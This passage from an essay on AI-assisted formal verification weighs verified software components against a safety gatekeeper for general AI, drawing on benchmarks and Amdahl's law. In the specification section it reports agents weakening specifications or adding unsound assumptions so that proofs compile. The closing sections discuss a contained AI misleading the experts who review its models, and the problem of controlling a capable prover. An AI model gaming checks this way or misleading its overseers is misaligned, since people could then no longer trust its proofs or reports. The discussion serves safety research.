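If three engineers each worked 40 hours a week and finished in four weeks, they would spend 480 hours, or 24 minutes of human work per line. The seL4 proof took roughly four hours per line, about ten times as much. This would be an excellent result, but the team size and schedule are invented, and the estimate excludes the cost of computing. The comparison would also overstate AI's advantage if the handshake code were easier to verify than a kernel.

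ARIA's Blue Teams may soon provide better evidence. Ideally, their reports would include the number of verified lines, the hours people worked, the computing cost and who wrote the specification. Otherwise, a team could claim a low cost per line by leaving out the labour that AI hadn't replaced.

### Proofs that remain out of reach

Much of the world's important software does several things at once, which makes it harder to verify. If two parts of a program each take ten steps, those steps can interleave in 184,756 orders. With 30 steps each, there are more than 100 million billion. A good proof covers all the orders together by using an invariant, a property that every step preserves. Old code that many people have modified may have no such invariant until someone fixes the program. AI's success on short, separate functions is therefore weak evidence about how well it would handle this work.

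These results also don't show that AI can prove a frontier neural network safe. The network's behaviour depends on an enormous number of numerical values that were set by training, not chosen by an engineer. The length of the proof is one difficulty, and another is that the network may not meet its specification. If a specification says that a chatbot never helps anyone build a weapon, but users keep finding prompts that make it do so, the statement is false and no sound checker will accept a proof of it. Better provers help more if developers can replace the network with an ordinary program, as Tegmark proposes, or put a verified limit around it.

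Physical systems add a different problem because mathematicians can't define them exactly, as they can a Yang–Mills theory. A proof about a town's reserve power depends on a model of the wind over its turbines, and an AI could write a thousand such proofs in an afternoon without making that model more accurate.

### A forecast that came due in 2026

In 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro raised the possibility that within two years an AI might produce a verified industrial controller in an afternoon.

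The predictions about the speed of proofs were about right. OpenAI's average result in October took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and many of those results were far more difficult than the proof for a typical industrial controller. The predictions were too cautious in one respect, since few people in 2024 expected AI to settle Millennium problems two years later.

They were too optimistic about finished products. Experienced engineers still hope to verify 1,200 lines of networking code in days or weeks rather than an afternoon, and verifying a controller also requires a model of the machinery it controls. Most software still has no formal specification for an AI to verify it against.

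## What faster proofs leave slow, and which strategy gains

When proofs become easy to produce, someone still has to write the missing specification, model the system's surroundings, audit the result and persuade people to use it. AI speeds up these jobs by very different amounts, and the two strategies need them in different proportions.

| Work | For a verified component | For a gatekeeper for general AI | Does AI speed it up? |
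|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search | Most of the labour until recently | A large part of the labour | Yes, greatly |
| Specification | Often short, sometimes based on a public standard | Has to cover every effect that matters | Partly, because AI writes quick drafts that are often wrong |
| World modelling | A processor, a message format and an attacker | People, markets, biology and other AI systems | Partly, by drafting models and finding errors |
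| Human audit | One specification and a few assumptions | The same, for a vastly larger model | A little so far |
| Adoption | Each owner decides alone | Developers have to accept limits on their most valuable product | Hardly at all |

### A kernel verified in 102 days

A project at MIT shows how much AI can take over. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small kernel for teaching operating systems, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. At 6,657 lines, xv6 is a little shorter than seL4, but proofs about it are much harder because it runs on several processor cores at once and allows interruptions almost anywhere.

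The work took 102 days, including the time to build a new framework for the proofs. Even if both researchers worked on it full time, that is a little over half a person-year, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4. The comparison leaves out the cost of the AI. The xv6 theorem is also weaker in one respect. seL4's proof rules out endless loops, but xv6 could hang without violating anything the researchers proved.

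Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, helped write about 1.6 million lines of proof in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean. The proof checker verified these lines, so nobody had to read them. But the researchers laid out a detailed plan and were heavily involved in designing the specifications and the layers of the proof. Their instructions to the AI were about three times as long as their paper.

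The main theorem covers what appears on the screen. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. A kernel that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, so the researchers ran the system and confirmed that it prints. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets, which would matter a great deal to anyone using the kernel to confine an AI.

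AI agents also can't find every proof yet. *Vero* (2026) tests whether they can verify entire software repositories. The best agent, GPT-5.5, met about 87% of the individual specifications. It mostly missed the hardest ones, which required it to discover shared invariants and organise them into a library that later proofs could use.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the central bottleneck is now checking that a specification matches what the user meant. Unlike a program, which people can test against its specification, the specification can be tested only against what the user has in mind.

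Even a simple request can be ambiguous. If someone asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, they might want to keep one 2 or neither. Experts also miss errors in precise statements. Lahiri describes an AI-written specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An automated test found the mistake by changing correct answers into wrong ones and checking whether the specification rejected them.

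The same problem affects real software. OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, avoids writing specifications by hand by starting from the small test programs that developers already use to feed random data into their libraries. It has an agent prove that each test program doesn't crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The project has covered 239 test programs for 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs.

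*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such a proof can miss. A library reads data from a stream, and the test program opens the stream, reads once and closes it. The proof that the test program never crashes is valid. But if the stream holds 64 bytes and a user reads 40 bytes twice, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end, a kind of mistake that can expose secrets. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the test program never reads twice.

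Lim and colleagues propose test programs that can make any permitted sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. They expect proofs about these programs to be harder, because each proof has to cover sequences of any length. So proofs have recently come to take less effort partly because the statements being proved are easier, and better specifications will reduce that saving.

### How often AI-written specifications are right

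*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement. It gave AI agents 581 programming-contest problems, described in ordinary language, and asked them to write a formal specification of the valid inputs and correct outputs for each. If a problem asks for the first position at which a number appears in a sorted list, for example, a specification that accepts any position where the number appears is too loose.

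To catch such errors, they used the contests' official tests, along with inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. The open models they tried scored 21.5–25.5%.

For nearly a fifth of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a specification that accepted everything it should but also something it shouldn't. This is the more dangerous kind of error, because a verifier could then certify a faulty program. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which the model had written a wrong specification, and found that it could still write a correct program for 153 of them.

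People also can't simply ask the AI to check its own work. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49. Even if it had also approved all its correct ones, about one in eight of its approvals would have been wrong.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower success rate, but the result is harder to interpret. The best model's specifications passed on only 28% of 164 short problems. Specifications written by human experts passed all the positive tests on only 30%, because the AI that had to prove things about them often failed. Many of the AI's other errors were invalid Rocq, which a computer catches at once.

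These results come from models available between late 2025 and spring 2026, and Agarwal and colleagues allowed only $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. Newer models with more time would surely do better. But contest problems are short and have known answers, and a gatekeeper's builders won't have hidden tests to show whether they have specified safety correctly.

An AI may also weaken a specification to make the proof easier. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reports case studies in which agents tended to do this, or to add unsound assumptions, if it let the proof compile. It recommends that human experts own the specifications and leave the local proof work to the agents. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) also warns against having AI work on specifications and proofs together without special care.

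### What people still have to read

ARIA expects that as proof search scales up, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and surrounding assumptions. It is funding tools that would help people audit these by showing edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

Some evidence suggests that this can work. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which several AI-written programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The developers answered questions such as whether the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should include 2 once or twice, and they never had to read a formula.

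This suits a component, because its users usually know what it should do in a particular case. Engineers can also compare a component with a public standard. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified. The proofs did not catch a defect in the software's encoder for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, because of a gap between the standard and the formal specification. The paper suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications, which would close such gaps for everyone.

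A gatekeeper's auditors will face questions that nobody can answer confidently, such as whether a new financial product would make a banking crisis more likely. A tool can find such a question quickly, but experts may need months of research to answer it.

### How much time faster proofs save

Suppose AI makes a share *f* of a project's work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

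1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The following values are invented for illustration.

| Project | Time without AI | *f* | Time if *s* = 10 | Time if *s* is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | 10 years | 0.6 | 4.6 years | 4 years |
| Component | 2 years | 0.9 | 4.6 months | 2.4 months |

The gatekeeper's 4.6 years consist of four years of work that AI doesn't speed up and 0.6 years of work that would take six years without AI. If AI made that second part 100 times faster instead of ten, the builders would save only about another six months. If the speedup stayed at ten times but applied to 80% of the work instead of 60%, they would save almost two years. A modest AI that helps with models and specifications would therefore save the gatekeeper's builders more time than a superb prover would.

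AI speeds up work on the component by a factor of more than five and on the gatekeeper by just over two, but it saves more years on the gatekeeper. Which saving matters depends on when transformative AI arrives. If both projects start in January 2027, AI's help would move the component's completion from the end of 2028 to May 2027, and the gatekeeper's from the end of 2036 to August 2031.

If transformative AI arrives at the start of 2028, the component is ready in time only with faster proofs, and the gatekeeper is late either way. If it arrives in 2034, the gatekeeper is ready in time only with faster proofs, and the component is ready either way. If it arrives in 2050, both are ready even without faster proofs. If it arrives around 2030, one component is ready and the gatekeeper is late with or without faster proofs, but faster proofs would let the component team finish twelve similar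 components one after another in 4.6 years, instead of two.

The component's figures leave out installation. If a utility needs another year to install the component, faster proofs cut the total from three years to about 1.4, a factor of just over two, which is the same as the gatekeeper's. The component strategy's apparent speed advantage therefore depends on customers installing it quickly.

### The case that components gain most

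Components have short specifications, and many already have users. OSS-Verify could cover 123 libraries because their developers had already written the test programs. A mistake in a component's specification is also easier to recover from. Once somebody notices that a library fails on the second read, its developers can correct the specification, have an AI redo the proof and send out an update. Easier proofs make each correction easier, which removes one of seL4's main drawbacks, the work of redoing proofs when the software changes.

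People can also leave more of the work to the AI when the result is easy to specify. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that built verified checkers for the answers of automated logic solvers, with no human reviewing the code. One checker was as fast as the fastest unverified one. People still had to trust some parts, mainly the specifications, the proof checkers' core programs, the compilers and a few programs that read the input.

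But verifying more components doesn't stop an AI from misusing permission it was given. In the earlier comparison of strategies, faster proofs raise *c*, the share of risk that verified components remove, only up to a limit that depends on how much of the danger involves breaking into computers.

### The case that the gatekeeper gains most

A gatekeeper works only if all its parts work, so its chance of success can rise a lot when an unlikely part becomes likely. Suppose there is a 5% chance of producing proofs on the necessary scale and an independent 20% chance of building a world model that people can audit. The chance of both is 1%. If AI raises the first chance to 90%, the chance of both rises to 18%. A component project that already has a 90% chance of success can't improve nearly as much.

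In this example the world model is now the main obstacle, so the argument is much stronger if AI can help with that too. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes using AI to search the scientific literature for hypotheses, which other AI systems could weigh against each other. People would still audit the models.

Dalrymple has a further reason to think people could audit the result. He told The Cognitive Revolution that for hundreds of years good scientific theories have turned out to be short, while good engineering designs, such as a computer chip with billions of parts, can be too complicated for anyone to understand. He thinks science already has roughly the right theories for anything that affects infrastructure, because physicists have tested them at energies and distances far beyond any that matter to a power station. People might not understand a superintelligent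 AI's proof that a plan is safe, but the scientific community could just about understand the assumptions behind it.

For example, the equations for how fluids move are short but very hard to solve. A neural network might propose an approximate solution, and a checker could then measure how far that solution departs from the equations. People would have to audit the equations but not the network.

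This is a good argument about the laws of physics, but a model of a power grid also has to include engineering details, such as which lines connect to which substations, how engineers have set each safety switch and how much load each transformer can take. The model needs these details however short the laws are, and some of them will be out of date. AI could help compare them with maintenance records, but somebody may still have to visit the substation. Dalrymple's argument also doesn't apply to people, because there is no comparably short and accurate theory of their behaviour.

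Even a good model of a machine can be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official formal description of the RISC-V processor design, about as favourable a case for world modelling as one could hope for, and still found a bug in it. But they found the bug during verification, so faster proofs may help people test their models as well as use them.

Faster proofs therefore help a gatekeeper for a power grid far more than one for general AI, where the hardest parts are modelling people and accounting for what nobody thought to model. For the next few years, verified components seem likely to gain most, because engineers can use faster proofs almost immediately. The gatekeeper could gain more in the 2030s if AI becomes good at modelling and people find a way to audit its models much faster.

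### When the prover is also the danger

The AI that makes a gatekeeper practical may arrive at about the same time as the AI the gatekeeper is supposed to contain, or they may be the same AI. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, did better at verification than systems built around a fixed proof method. Training these agents to do long programming tasks is therefore likely to make them better at proofs and more capable of acting on their own. The OSS-Verify agent found bugs while trying to prove software correct, and an attacker could use the same skill.

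The gatekeeper's builders need a period when AI can help them and they can still control it. On the invented numbers, that period would have to last 4.6 years if they did nothing until good provers existed. They can shorten it by doing the slow work first. If they had already spent four years on models, specifications and agreements, the accelerated work would take only another 0.6 years. In practice they can't completely separate the slow work from the accelerated work, because failed proofs reveal errors in the models. But it makes sense to spend scarce human time on the parts that AI won't speed up, and ARIA's decision to fund theory and audit tools instead of its own prover fits this reasoning.

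The interval could exist if AI became good at proofs well before it became good at acting independently. There is some evidence for this from 2026, when AI settled part of a Millennium problem but none of the six models in Hong's tests met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A plausible reason for the gap is that a proof checker gives an AI instant and reliable feedback, while an employer's judgment is slow and vague.

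Nobody knows how long the gap will last. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* dates the breakthrough in formal proof to the models of late 2025. If AI that needs a gatekeeper arrives at the end of 2027, the gap will last about two years, and about half of it has already passed. If it arrives at the end of 2031, the gap will last about six years. The forecasts that followed METR's report on Anthropic make the shorter gap quite possible.

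Restricted deployment could extend the interval by letting people use an AI that would be too dangerous to release. Proof search suits this unusually well, because the AI needs no internet connection and a small program can check its output. Dalrymple thinks containment is the easy part, but he says nobody can yet reach the highest of the five security levels set by the research organisation RAND for protecting AI models. He expects this to be possible in a few years. For now, developers sell their general agents to ordinary programmers, who often connect them to the internet.

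World modelling is harder to do safely with a contained AI, because experts have to read the AI's drafts and discuss them with it, which gives it a chance to mislead them. Ammann proposes using narrow AI for this job. That would be safer, but builders in a hurry will be tempted to use general agents if they prove better at modelling.

A slowdown could also create the interval, and it would help more now than it would have before AI could write proofs. Back then, a one-year pause would have given the builders time for a tenth of the ten-year plan. With faster proofs, it gives them time for about 22%, provided they can keep using existing AI. Even infinitely fast proofs would raise that to only 25%, because people would still have four years of work to do.

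Dalrymple has given up on a joint slowdown, but he still thinks an agreement to keep the most capable models from the general public is feasible. That agreement would make restricted deployment easier. It wouldn't give the gatekeeper's builders more time, though, because developers could keep training more capable AI for themselves and their chosen customers.
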